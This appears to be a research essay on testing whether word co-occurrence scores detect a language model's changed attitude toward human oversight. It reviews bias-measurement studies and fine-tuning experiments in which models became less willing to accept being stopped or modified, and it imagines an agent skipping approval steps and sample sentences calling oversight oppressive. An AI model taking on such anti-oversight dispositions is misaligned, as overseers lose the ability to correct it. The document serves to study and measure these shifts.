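Researchers have also tried to count references to values directly. A value dictionary lists words for each value. Its designers assume that authors refer more often to the values they consider important, so they treat mentioning a value as a sign of endorsing it. The best-known example follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). It contains 1,068 words, and its designers checked it against authors' reports of their own values, among other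 things.

In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) applied this dictionary to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old. They asked the model to elaborate on 57 items from a values questionnaire, five times each, and counted the dictionary words in its answers. For every value, the list that matched the prompt had the highest count. On average, 42% of the dictionary words in the answers came from the matching list, compared with 10% expected by chance.

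That result shows that the dictionary can identify the subject of a text, since the model wrote about security when asked to. In a second test, where the prompt was only the name of a value, "security" and "power" were among the most frequent dictionary words, so some of the matches probably came from the model repeating the prompt. The experiment didn't test whether the answers spoke for or against a value. The security list includes "danger" and "threat", so "Oversight is a threat" and "Oversight protects us from threats" would both raise B's score for security.

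Fischer and colleagues concluded that the model showed little explicit value bias, although words for universalism were the most common with all three kinds of prompt they tried. Those words include "society" and "social", which one would expect in almost any short essay on a value. They also used raw counts without adjusting for the length of the word lists, which range from 85 to 140 words. They acknowledge that dictionaries can contain ambiguous words and report that theirs did poorly at identifying the values in the questionnaire items themselves. A short item contains few words to count, as does a single sentence about oversight.

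### Extracting what a passage asserts

Friedman and colleagues replace the word list with a language model that writes out the claims in a paragraph. It labels each claim as an observation ("colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems"), an evaluation ("hospitals in urban areas are corrupt") or an agenda (a claim about what people should do). It also records whether the author or someone mentioned in the text holds the claim. A second model then classifies a passage as agreeing with, contradicting or neutral toward any given statement.

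The researcher could use the statement "Human oversight of AI systems does more harm than good". A good classifier would mark "Oversight is not a threat" as contradicting it and the sarcastic sentence about unfinished work as agreeing. Recording who holds each claim would keep the critics' opinions separate from the author's. Bhatia and colleagues' stance classifier works similarly, but it classifies whole answers without separating the claims in them.

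Accuracy depends on the kind of text. The classifier's F1 score was 0.97 on a test set built from survey statements about values, but 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. F1 penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. For the extraction step, two judges could not tell the model's lists of claims from lists written by people, but the test set had only 32 paragraphs.

A classifier can create a false shift if it makes more mistakes on one version than on the other. Suppose that 10% of passages from both A and B oppose oversight, and that the classifier catches 80% of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other passages in A's plain style and 10% of those in B's more hedged style. It will report opposition in 12.5% of A's passages and 17% of B's. The researcher therefore has to label a sample from each version by hand and estimate the classifier's error rates separately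 for each. Word counts don't have this problem, since "harmful" is the same string in both corpora, but they don't show whether a sentence supports or opposes oversight.

Friedman and colleagues call the extracted values plausible implications and warn against attributing them to a text's author. The warning applies especially to a model that has been told what to argue. To learn what B favours, the researcher needs prompts that let B choose a side, such as a request for a memo on whether a laboratory should keep its review board. Counting words can still help her decide what to read. If "burdensome" and "delay" are the collocates of "oversight" that rose most from A to B, it makes sense to start with the sentences containing them, alongside a random sample of the rest.

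## Whether associations predict decisions

Suppose the researcher reads the sentences and finds that version B criticises oversight more often than version A. The sixth premise is that a model that criticises oversight more often in its writing also decides against it more often, for example by advising a laboratory to close its review board or by skipping an approval step during a task. Most research on this link concerns social stereotypes, where researchers can measure an association and then look for a matching decision.

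### GPT-4's pairings and its choices between people

The best evidence for a link comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the journal version of the work that introduced the LLM Word Association Test. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, the pairing test and a matching decision test for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one decision prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The answer scores 1 if Julia gets the wedding workshop and 0 if she gets the management workshop, so an unbiased model averages 0.5.

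On average, the models' decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The published test statistic implies that about 61% of decisions followed the stereotype, excluding the one-fifth of cases in which a model refused.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, then used logistic regression to test whether the pairings predicted the decisions. For each increase of 1 in the pairing score, which is the distance from no stereotyping to complete stereotyping, the odds of a stereotyped decision rose by a factor of 2.68, with an interval from 2.12 to 3.38. (The paper calls this an increase in the "chance" of such a decision, but a logistic regression estimates odds.) If decisions were evenly split at a score of 0, about 73% would be stereotyped at a score of 1. The relation is clear, but a rise of 0.1 in the score would move the share of stereotyped decisions only from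 50% to about 52.5%.

Bias scores from word vectors predicted the decisions less well than the pairing scores did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used vectors from two other OpenAI models, which may have weakened the predictions. However, the pairing scores also predicted decisions better in a small Llama 3 model whose vectors are public.

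### Objections to the design

The two tasks are very similar. In another decision prompt, a Black and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". This is close to the pairing test, with two words instead of sixteen. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity may make the decisions less realistic, but they matched the tasks on purpose, because earlier studies had compared associations and decisions with different content. Matching is a sensible way to test whether any link exists, but it can't show how far the link extends to decisions that look nothing like a word test.

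Putting both tasks in one prompt creates another problem. Once GPT-4 has written "Julia" after "wedding", it may give Julia the wedding workshop to stay consistent with that answer. The relation between associations and decisions might be weaker, or absent, if the two tasks were in separate conversations. Bai and colleagues combined them because psychologists who study this question need both scores from the same person, and they treated each run of GPT-4 as an individual.

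The two tests give less support for the link when run separately. Larger models had more stereotyped pairings, but the bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. Each test found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the two exceptions were different. The pairings showed no bias about Asian or Hispanic names, but the decisions disadvantaged people with those names. For Buddhism and body weight, only the pairings showed bias.

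Jessica Hullman's response to the preprint, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that the result is unsurprising because post-training changes a model's responses to certain kinds of input but can't remove every unwanted correlation it learned from an enormous amount of text. Researchers will therefore always be able to construct a prompt and a related decision that show bias, and the size of the effect will depend on which prompts they sample. Hullman suggests asking how often a task occurs in real use. People probably use models often to rank job applications but rarely to assign keywords to preschoolers.

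The later paper *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) applied the same pair of tests to ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, using six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers. For five of the traits, such as being uneducated or rural, pairings and decisions mostly agreed. For the sixth, friendliness, which is the only positive trait, nine of the 14 significant pairing results linked dialect speakers to *unfriendly* words. But when the models had to match two employees with a "chatty" and a "distant" new colleague, they followed the human stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly, so predictions based only on the pairings would often have been wrong.

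Whenever a researcher picks a decision to represent an association, the two may not correspond exactly. For example, being a good match for a chatty colleague may not be quite the same as being friendly.

### Chilean surnames

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used decisions that look much less like a word test. Surnames in Santiago carry information about social class. Earlier research on more than four million residents found that high-status surnames formed a distinct cluster concentrated in elite neighbourhoods. The experiment used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be rare and a model might react to rarity alone.

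1. To measure association, the prompt gives a surname and asks the model to divide exactly 100 probability points among outcomes ordered by status. It does this for the prestige of the person's university and for the type of secondary school. The score is the average number of points on high-status outcomes.
2. To measure decisions, the model scores 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contains four kinds of relevant evidence, and the instructions say how much weight each should get. The model sees the same profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.
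3. The decision effect is the average difference between the scores for the elite and common versions of the same profile.

Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. The table shows the elite surnames' advantage over the common ones. Decision effects are in standard deviations of the model's scores.

| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision effect | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
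| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | Not shown |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | Not shown |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | Not shown |

Elite surnames received significantly more high-status points than common ones in seven of the eight models. In the other, GPT-5.4 Nano, the interval for the difference included zero (−0.2 to 12.1). Elite surnames also received more of these points than rare ones in all eight models, so their unusualness can't fully explain the result.

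The decisions hardly changed. Before collecting the data, the study set ±0.10 standard deviations as the largest effect it would treat as negligible, and it called an effect "equivalent to zero" only if the data ruled out anything larger in either direction. Five models met this standard. The intervals for the two GPT models were too wide to tell whether they did. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite surnames (p = 0.04), but if no model had any bias, the chance of at least one such result among eight would still be about a third.

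Gemini had the largest association of any model, but it had no measurable effect on decisions. A model that has an association also may not state it. When the prompt allowed models to answer that a surname is not enough to go on, GPT-5.4 Mini always did so, despite its 41-point difference in the forced version. Gemini gave that answer for every common surname but for none of the elite ones.

One decision effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the association scores did not predict it. Qwen scored applicants with surnames lower than those without, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

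An association of this kind may simply reflect factual knowledge. Straattaal, for example, is a way of speaking that developed in Dutch cities through contact between Dutch and the languages of migrants. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, found that models consistently paired its words with people from a migration background, and that larger and newer models did so more strongly. A model that has learned where Straattaal comes from should make that connection, just as a model that has learned which surnames are common among wealthy Chileans should associate those surnames with wealth. The association alone does not show whether a model uses this knowledge to mark down an applicant.

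### Why eight models are too few

Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The observed correlation would have had to reach about 0.71 to be significant.

The estimate is also sensitive to how decision effects are measured. It uses score points, which aren't comparable across models because DeepSeek and Llama scored the profiles on a very different scale from the others. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19.

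The researcher wants to know how often the model with the higher association score also has the larger decision bias. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, this happens for a randomly chosen pair of models with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.20 gives 56%, barely better than a coin toss. The ends of the interval give about 30% and 79%, so she can't tell from the data whether the association score is useful or misleading.

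The study also matched each elite surname with a common one and compared association with decisions for the ten pairs in each model. Across the 80 cases, the correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.57). If the cases were independent, the confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.28, which seems to exclude a strong relation. But they are not independent, because the same ten pairs recur in all eight models. If the study spread its 192 profiles evenly, each decision effect also comes from only about 19 profiles, and the noise in such small samples pulls a correlation towards zero.

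A more basic reason not to rely on either correlation is that it will be low if surnames hardly affect decisions in any of the models, since the associations then have almost nothing to predict. This is true even if associations and decisions would be strongly linked in a less constrained task. The five equivalence results are better evidence because they show directly that a large association can exist without a matching decision effect.

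These results hold for one set of prompts in one setting. The study plan included repeating some runs, trying an English-language version and testing DeepSeek through another provider, but only if the cost so far stayed below $6.75. It came to $7.10, so Abdullah X left these checks out.

### Association and fairness in older models

Researchers had found similar gaps before chatbots became common. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared association scores from word vectors with bias in applications, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about women and about men. Across hundreds of trained models and settings, they found no consistent correlation. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, point out that null results of this sort came from measures based on a model's internal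 representations. Such results don't rule out a link for associations that researchers elicit with prompts, as Bai and colleagues did.

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) ask whether a model with biased associations also works less well for the people those associations are about. They define fairness as equal accuracy for different groups of users, and they use a thought experiment to show that it can be independent of association bias.

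In a hypothetical population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, everybody uses one word for positive feelings, one for neutral ones and one for negative ones. Each group also uses another group's name as an insult for things it dislikes. Northerners say "eastern", easterners say "western", westerners say "southern" and southerners say "northern". A program trained on their texts to recognise sentiment will associate all four names with negative feelings.

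If an engineer removes the association between "northern" and negativity to be fair to northerners, the change doesn't help them, because they never use the word. It also hurts southerners, because the program no longer detects one of their two ways of complaining. Removing the bias would help northerners only if they used the word "northern" more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite several cases where the opposite is true. Democrats on Twitter, for instance, mention Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do.

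The argument is valid, but it covers only northerners who use the program. The program can still harm northerners when other people use it to assess them. If a company screens job references with the unmodified program, a reference that calls someone "northern" will count as negative, whoever wrote it. So the thought experiment doesn't show that associations are irrelevant to decisions about the people they concern. The sixth premise bears more directly on that question.

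Cabello and colleagues also compared three association measures with two fairness measures in 13 older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa. The association measures score how strongly a model links "he" and "she" to occupations. The fairness measures compare how well a model's guesses for a missing word match men's guesses and women's guesses. They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but the numbers in their tables are less decisive. If we ignore whether the bias in one of the association measures favours "he" or "she", five of the six correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19, and the sixth is 0.61. With six comparisons and only 13 models, we can't tell whether the 0.61 is chance or a real correlation.

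### Biases that form during a task

Even a perfect measure of a model's existing associations would miss a bias that develops later. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game from psychology. The model advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 vacancies. For each one, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learns whether the hire succeeded. It earns a point for every success. The model is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

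The jobs fall into four classes, such as those that need both warmth and competence (doctors) and those that people think need neither (janitors). Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group's hires were, from 0 (spread evenly over the classes) to 2 (all in one class). Random choices would score 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only a few jobs. Human players averaged 0.84. The leading models of each company averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did.

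Did the models perhaps already associate "Tufa" with medicine, because of how the word sounds? If so, the Tufa should end up in the same jobs every time. Instead, the groups' jobs varied from one game to the next about as much as they did with human players. The bias seems to have come from early luck. A model that had hired a successful Tufa doctor kept hiring Tufa doctors and never found out that the others were just as good. (Claude Sonnet 4 varied much less between games when it answered without reasoning, so an existing preference may have played some part there.)

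A pairing test before the game could not have predicted which group would get which jobs, because that depended on experiences the model had not yet had. Similarly, an agent might start a long task with no objection to supervision, find that asking for approval usually delays its work, and stop asking, even though nothing it had written before would suggest this.

Labels can also affect decisions when agents have little experience to draw on and the labels carry no stereotype. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points among the others over ten rounds. When an agent had to give away all ten points, the label alone led it to favour its own group by a median of about 6 points. When it could keep points for itself, the effect fell to about 2 points. The agents and labels were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent favouritism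 came from the form of the decision.

### Choosing between people and scoring them

The form of the decision may also explain much of the disagreement between the workshop and surname experiments, because a stereotype has far more influence when there is little other information. In the workshop prompt, the model generates the profiles itself, including any qualifications. It also has to give one workshop to each person, so it can't treat them alike. In the Chilean experiment, the model is given four kinds of evidence and their weights, and it scores one applicant at a time.

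A forced choice also magnifies small preferences. Suppose a model scores applicants, and the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across applicants. It gives one group an extra half a point, and its score for the same applicant varies by about 1 point from run to run. The bias is 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the Chilean study's margin. But if an employer compares two equally qualified people, one from each group, and picks the one with the higher score, the favoured person will win about 64% of the time. The same model could therefore pass the equivalence test and still make choices as lopsided as those Bai and colleagues observed.

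Which result matters depends on how people will use the model. Even a small bias in scores can make a difference when selection is strict. If an employer's cutoff accepts the top 10% of applicants from one group, and an equally qualified group gets a bonus of 0.10 standard deviations, the edge of the margin, then about 12% of the second group would be accepted. For Claude Sonnet 5, the data rule out a bonus much above 0.03, and a bonus of that size would have a far smaller effect.

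To compare the two forms, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge one person at a time and answer yes or no. GPT-4 agreed that a female student should study science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. They report less bias than in the relative task, though it didn't disappear. Across all the stereotypes, GPT-4 agreed to unfavourable assignments 85% of the time for people from marginalised groups and 59% for others. For favourable assignments, the rates were 97% for marginalised groups and 93% for others, so a test that used only favourable assignments would have missed most of the bias.

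### From stereotypes to oversight

Nearly all of this evidence is about social groups and comes from prompts that force a model to reveal its associations. The researcher's counts come from free text about a policy, where a model may seldom express such associations.

Bui and colleagues come closest to her method. Their models wrote short profiles of the two people before each decision, and Bui and colleagues used a weighted log odds ratio to compare the words in these profiles. In a task about education, words such as "professor" and "academic" were typical of profiles of standard German speakers, while "linguist" and "dialect" were typical of dialect speakers. The models also steered dialect speakers towards jobs that require less education, so word counts and decisions broadly agreed, although "linguist" hardly suggests a lack of education. But the comparison doesn't show whether the profiles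 with the most stereotyped words led to the most stereotyped decisions. The word counts and decisions also aren't independent, because the model's input for each decision included the profiles.

Stereotypes may also be an unusual case. Companies train models not to act on them, which could weaken the link between associations and decisions more than for other subjects. The evidence from stereotypes therefore can't show whether training about oversight would change both what a model writes and what it does, or mostly what it writes.

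Bai and colleagues related pairings to decisions across runs of one model, and the Chilean study did so across models from different companies. The claim about B is instead that a *change* in its text goes with a change in its decisions. Two models might differ in both text and decisions because of their size or training data, even if an update to either one changed only its text.

To support the sixth premise, the researcher therefore has to give A and B decisions to make about oversight. She could ask each version to score proposals for supervising an AI system, choose between two otherwise equal proposals, and carry out tasks in which it can skip an approval step that slows it down. She should do this in separate conversations from the ones that supplied her corpus, so that a version's earlier words can't influence its choices. She should also run both versions in the same reasoning mode,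 because *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* showed that reasoning alone can change a score for pairings.

If B skips approval more often than A, she can report that regardless of the word counts. If the counts rose but the two models' decisions differed by no more than a margin she set beforehand, she can report a change only in what B writes.

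## Tests against a known change in the model

A researcher can learn whether versions A and B differ by giving both of them decisions to make. But she can't tell from this single comparison whether her word counts detect such differences in general, because they could agree with the decisions by luck. To test that, she can make several versions of a model, changing each in the same known direction but by a larger amount than the last, and check whether the score changes to match. Kaplan compares this to checking a laboratory scale against known weights before trusting it.

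### Rising shares of harmful advice

Kaplan published his instrument in October 2026. It grades answers rather than counting words, so its results are not direct evidence about co-occurrence. But his experiments show how to change a model by a known amount, and how misleading that amount can be. He used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

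1. Take 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one.
2. Fine-tune copies of a model on all 6,000 questions, changing only the share of harmful answers. This share is the dose.
3. Ask every copy questions about other subjects. Thirty of them test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
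4. Have a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sort each answer into categories, one of which counts as aligned.
5. Compare the share of aligned answers with that of the copy trained only on correct advice.

The last step uses that copy rather than the original model because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training Llama on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

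For the null test, every copy answered every question twice. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in two of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers changed, in percentage points, at each dose.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
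| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Accepting oversight, Qwen with reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |

Llama's answers shifted more as the share of harmful training answers rose, although the effect below 75% is unknown. Qwen's shifted steadily with reasoning off, but with reasoning on they barely changed until the share reached 90%. At 75%, the same weights produced a 30-point shift with reasoning off and no detectable shift with it on. In a separate run at 75%, even reasoning limited to 256 tokens, which was usually too few to finish, removed about four-fifths of the shift.

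Knowing how much a model was trained is therefore not enough to know how much its behaviour changed. If a researcher counted words in Qwen's answers at the 75% dose with reasoning on, a valid score should hardly change, so she would be wrong to reject it for not following the dose. To test the score, she has to compare it with another measure of the model's behaviour in the same mode.

A score can also change with the share of harmful training data for reasons other than the trait it is meant to measure. Kaplan used a published method to read traits from the models' internal activity, and in Qwen the reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the harmful share. But training on correct advice alone moved that reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. The reading evidently responds to fine-tuning in general as well as to power-seeking.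 Kaplan could easily have missed this without a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

In the study's only word count, Kaplan measured how often Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning. His first word list also counted mentions of the model "evaluating" its options, so he replaced it with a narrower one after seeing the data. With the new list, the unmodified model mentioned testing on 11–15% of questions. The figure was 75% when the conversation began with 100 harmful medical exchanges, but the model's answers about self-interest didn't become less aligned. This was an exploratory count of single mentions, not a co-occurrence measure, but it shows that word use can change substantially while the measured disposition stays the same.

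### Checking that the values changed

Training a model on hostile text may not make it hostile, so the researcher also has to check that the intended change occurred. The stance measure of Bhatia and colleagues can be used for this. They report the size of each change and its drift time, which is the fraction of training steps before the probability of a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. When they trained Llama on WildChat, the rise of 0.38 in neutral answers about immigration had a drift time of 0.09, so it was nearly complete after about a tenth of the training. A researcher who saved copies at equal intervals and treated them as equal doses would find most of the change in the first one or two.

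The study's main finding is that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, largely sets the values the model expresses. The examples explain much of this result. Of those related to the study's questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, and the models trained on each dataset shifted toward its more common stance.

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training, and they conclude that with two popular datasets it changed values very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style, so they contain little information about which stance to take. The conclusion seems too strong for climate change, where two of the three training algorithms they tried, SimPO and PPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and 0.20, respectively.

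They then made a dataset of opposing answers by having a model write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, training on the same data raised support for immigration by 0.53 with a third algorithm, DPO, and by 0.15 with SimPO. Support did not rise with PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model. If the researcher had used PPO and found that her word counts didn't change, she could not have told whether the counts can detect a value shift, because the model's support for immigration had not risen.

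### Known changes in text

The closest tests of co-occurrence scores come from research on how word meanings change. In *LSC-Eval*, Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025) planted changes in abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2019. For six terms, including "trauma" and "mental illness", they had GPT-4o rewrite neutral sentences to make them more positive or negative, or more or less intense. To broaden a term's meaning, they substituted it for a related word, for example replacing "anxiety" with "depression". They mixed the altered sentences into samples of 50, in shares rising from 20% to 100%.

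Baes and colleagues' sentiment score is a co-occurrence measure. It takes the words within five words of the term and averages people's ratings of how happy or unhappy those words are. The score followed the planted share in both directions, though about twice as strongly for positive changes as for negative ones (0.61 versus 0.31 standard deviations per standard deviation of the planted share). When they spread the original and altered sentences evenly over the samples, the trend disappeared, as expected. A small model trained to judge sentiment towards a particular term was more sensitive than the word score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

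XL-LEXEME, a leading method for detecting changes in meaning, did much worse. It compares vectors for a word in different contexts. Its score for overall change did not detect the planted changes in sentiment and intensity, and it detected the broadening for only two of the six terms.

The order is reversed for ordinary changes of meaning. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) scored words by changes in the words grammatically attached to them. For instance, "plane" lost adjectives like "horizontal" and gained ones like "military" as aircraft became common. Across four languages, the method's best scores had an average correlation of 0.239 with human judgements of how much each word had changed, compared with 0.583 for XL-LEXEME. How well a method detects changes of meaning is therefore a poor guide to whether it can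 detect a change of sentiment.

*LSC-Eval* provides little evidence about attitudes because of how it rewrites sentences. One example sentence given to GPT-4o says that child abuse is most likely when isolated parents react impulsively. The positive version says that abuse is less likely when they respond lovingly. This puts more pleasant words near "abuse" but doesn't express a more favorable attitude toward abuse. A score based on the pleasantness of nearby words would almost certainly rise anyway. Baes and colleagues also use the scores and the rewritten sentences to validate each other, which is circular, although the separate sentiment model gives some independent support.

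Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological Insights in Detecting Subtle Semantic Shifts*, came closer to testing for differences in attitude by comparing groups already known to disagree. They collected Reddit comments from a left-wing and a right-wing Dutch forum, and from forums for supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. In each language they picked twelve words with different connotations in the two forums. For example, "climate" was associated with hysteria on the right-wing Dutch forum and with a problem to solve on the left-wing one. As a null test, they also split the comments from each right-wing forum randomly into two halves. A method passes for a word if it finds a larger difference between the forums than between the halves.

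One method describes each target word by its PMI with the other words in the corpus, setting negative values to zero, and measures the distance between the two descriptions. It passed for all twelve words in both languages. Guessing would give that result in one language about once in 4,096 attempts. Methods that compared vectors for the word in context, from BERT or the related model XLM-R, passed for six to eleven of the twelve.

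Hoeken and colleagues suspected that BERT's earlier training was outweighing the new contexts, so they tested the method on an extreme artificial change. In a copy of the Trump comments, they removed the original mentions of "taxes" and then replaced every "guns" with "taxes". The method barely detected the change. The distance between "taxes" in its old and new contexts was 0.251, close to the 0.242 between "taxes" and itself in the original text and far below the 0.715 between "taxes" and "guns".

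PMI's perfect result calls for some caution because every English target word was rarer in the Clinton comments, often by a lot. For example, "islam" occurs 910 times there and about 54,000 times in each half of the Trump comments. PMI is noisier for rare words, and noise makes two descriptions differ more, so part of the measured difference may come from sample size. Sample size can't easily explain the whole result, though, because four of the Dutch words, including "socialist" and "capitalism", were more common on the left-wing forum. Noise should favour the wrong answer for those words, but PMI still passed the test.

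The larger limitation is that a distance can show that users of two forums write differently about "socialist", but not which group likes socialists. The forums also differ in much besides attitude, such as topics and slang, and the random halves don't control for those differences.

### The missing experiment

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that tested a co-occurrence score against a deliberately induced change in a language model's values, though several studies are similar.

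In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing whether co-occurrence measures can detect a known value shift. They retrained BERT on biased text to give it specific biases, then checked different scores against those biases. But the scores compare word vectors rather than word co-occurrence, and the bias they introduced was in the model's associations, not in what it favours.

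Qian and colleagues deliberately changed models, but they used co-occurrence counts as their evidence that the treatment had worked, so the same results can't also show that the counts are valid.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that after models were fine-tuned by political party, the odds that a sentence about "they" was negative rose by a factor of about 7.2, and the odds that it was positive fell by more than half. For sentences about "we", the odds of a negative sentence roughly doubled, while the odds of a positive one hardly changed. A researcher would hope to see changes like these after inducing partisanship. However, the study classified the sentiment of whole sentences rather than measuring word co-occurrence, and its regression compares fine-tuned models with unmodified ones, not models given different amounts of fine-tuning.

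Researchers can also compare a score with facts outside the text. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) sets out eight criteria for trusting a measure of bias, including whether it predicts patterns in American employment. The paper's own measure for word vectors correlated strongly with employment trends, while some older measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with them. The paper also proposes a measure for text, which counts three-sentence passages that mention an occupation together with words for only one group. Employment data can serve as a check because the census records who does each job. There is no comparable record of a language model's attitude toward oversight, so researchers have to create a known change in the model to test against.

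### A test for the "oversight" score

The researcher can't freely retrain a closed model, so she starts with an open one. Before generating any text, she fixes the score (the log odds ratio), the word lists, the window, the prompts and the smallest change that matters. She then writes a few thousand questions about supervising AI systems, with several answers to each, and fine-tunes copies of the model on different selections of answers. The prompts she uses to collect text should not resemble the training questions.

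| Test | What a valid score should do | What another result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words of each corpus | Stay near zero in every corpus | Word frequency alone can move the score |
| Compare two samples of one model, for 40 models | Show a change in about two of the 40 | With five or more, the intervals are probably too narrow |
| Fine-tune on a new style with the same attitude | Stay within a margin set beforehand | The score responds to style, so an update that changed only the prose could look like a value shift |
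| Fine-tune on rising shares of hostile answers | Rise as the model's measured hostility rises | With a narrow interval, the score is insensitive to this attitude; with a wide one, there is too little text to tell |
| Predict decisions on unseen tasks | Put the copies in roughly the right order | The score may describe what the models write, but it is no guide to what they do |

In the second test, five or more false changes would occur less than 5% of the time if the intervals were correct. She should also fine-tune twice on the same data with different random starting points. Kaplan found that changing the starting point alone could change some of his internal readings by about a fifth of their full shift. Sampling one finished model twice doesn't show this kind of difference.

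For the style-only copy, she has neutral answers rewritten with longer sentences, more hedging and words like "detrimental" in place of "harmful". Preference training can change vocabulary in a similar way. She then has to check that the copy's attitude did not change, because the shift on climate change in the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues came from pairs of answers that differed mostly in style.

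The series of hostile answers needs the most thought. If those answers are full of "oppressive" and "harmful", the copies may simply learn to write these words near "oversight". The score would rise, as the sentiment score did in *LSC-Eval*, and nobody would know whether it had followed the attitude or the vocabulary. She can separate the two by training four further sets of copies on answers like these:

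| Attitude in the training answers | Words from the negative list? | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against oversight | Yes | "Oversight is oppressive." | Rise |
| Against oversight | No | "Laboratories do better work without oversight." | Rise |
| In favour | Yes | "Without oversight these systems are dangerous." | Not rise |
| In favour | No | "Oversight makes these systems better." | Not rise |

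A score measures attitude if it rises in the first two rows, and vocabulary if it rises only in the first and third. The second row is a fair test because the prompts let the copies choose their own words, and a model that had become hostile to oversight would presumably use some of the listed words eventually. A simple count of negative words seems most likely to fail in the third row, because so many sentences in favour of oversight mention danger.

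For each share of hostile answers used in training, the researcher should measure the trained copy's attitude separately, by reading a sample of its answers or using a stance classifier that she has checked by hand. The co-occurrence score should follow this measured attitude rather than the share of hostile answers in training. If the model can reason, she should run every test with reasoning on and off.

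She will need more text than in the original example. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection. With the clustered standard error of 0.287 calculated earlier, the log odds ratio would have to change by 0.80, which means multiplying the odds by about 2.2. Detecting a change by a factor of 1.5 would take about four times as much text, which an open model can generate from new prompts with little compute.

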